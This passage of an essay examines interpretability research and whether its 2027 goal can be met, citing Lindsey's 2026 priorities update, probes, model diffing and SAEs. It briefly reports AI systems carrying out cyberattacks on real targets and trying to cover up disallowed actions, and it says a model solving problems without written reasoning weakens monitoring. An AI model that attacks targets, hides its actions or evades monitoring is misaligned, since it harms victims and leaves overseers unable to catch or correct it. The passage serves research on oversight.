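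Sceptics, including Nanda, doubt that the ambitious version can work, however fast it goes. His team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, maintains that work on specific safety problems has already shown more promise. Hyperdimensional is hopeful about Cammarata's results but describes the field as "very far from being solved". These doubts don't rule out Amodei's scan, but they suggest that it would have to work without an understanding of the whole model.

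By late 2026, Anthropic's researchers had moved in that direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted its priorities to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that other ways of monitoring models are getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may catch less. Lindsey therefore wants tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly. The team also investigates real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and often needs to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

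The change separates the 2027 goal from the attempt to map everything. A laboratory could meet the goal with probes, lenses and model diffing if together they caught most problems, and even a dictionary at every layer wouldn't guarantee success. The change doesn't mean that Anthropic has abandoned dictionaries, as its *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, includes new work on SAEs.

No published test seems to show that interpretability reliably detects most model problems in a frontier model. Such a test would need many different planted flaws, auditors who didn't know what to look for, and a count of false alarms. If "by 2027" includes the whole of that year, Anthropic had about 13 months left when Lindsey's update appeared on 3 December. Research that produces useful results in 6 to 18 months would do so between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it would miss the deadline even if it succeeded.
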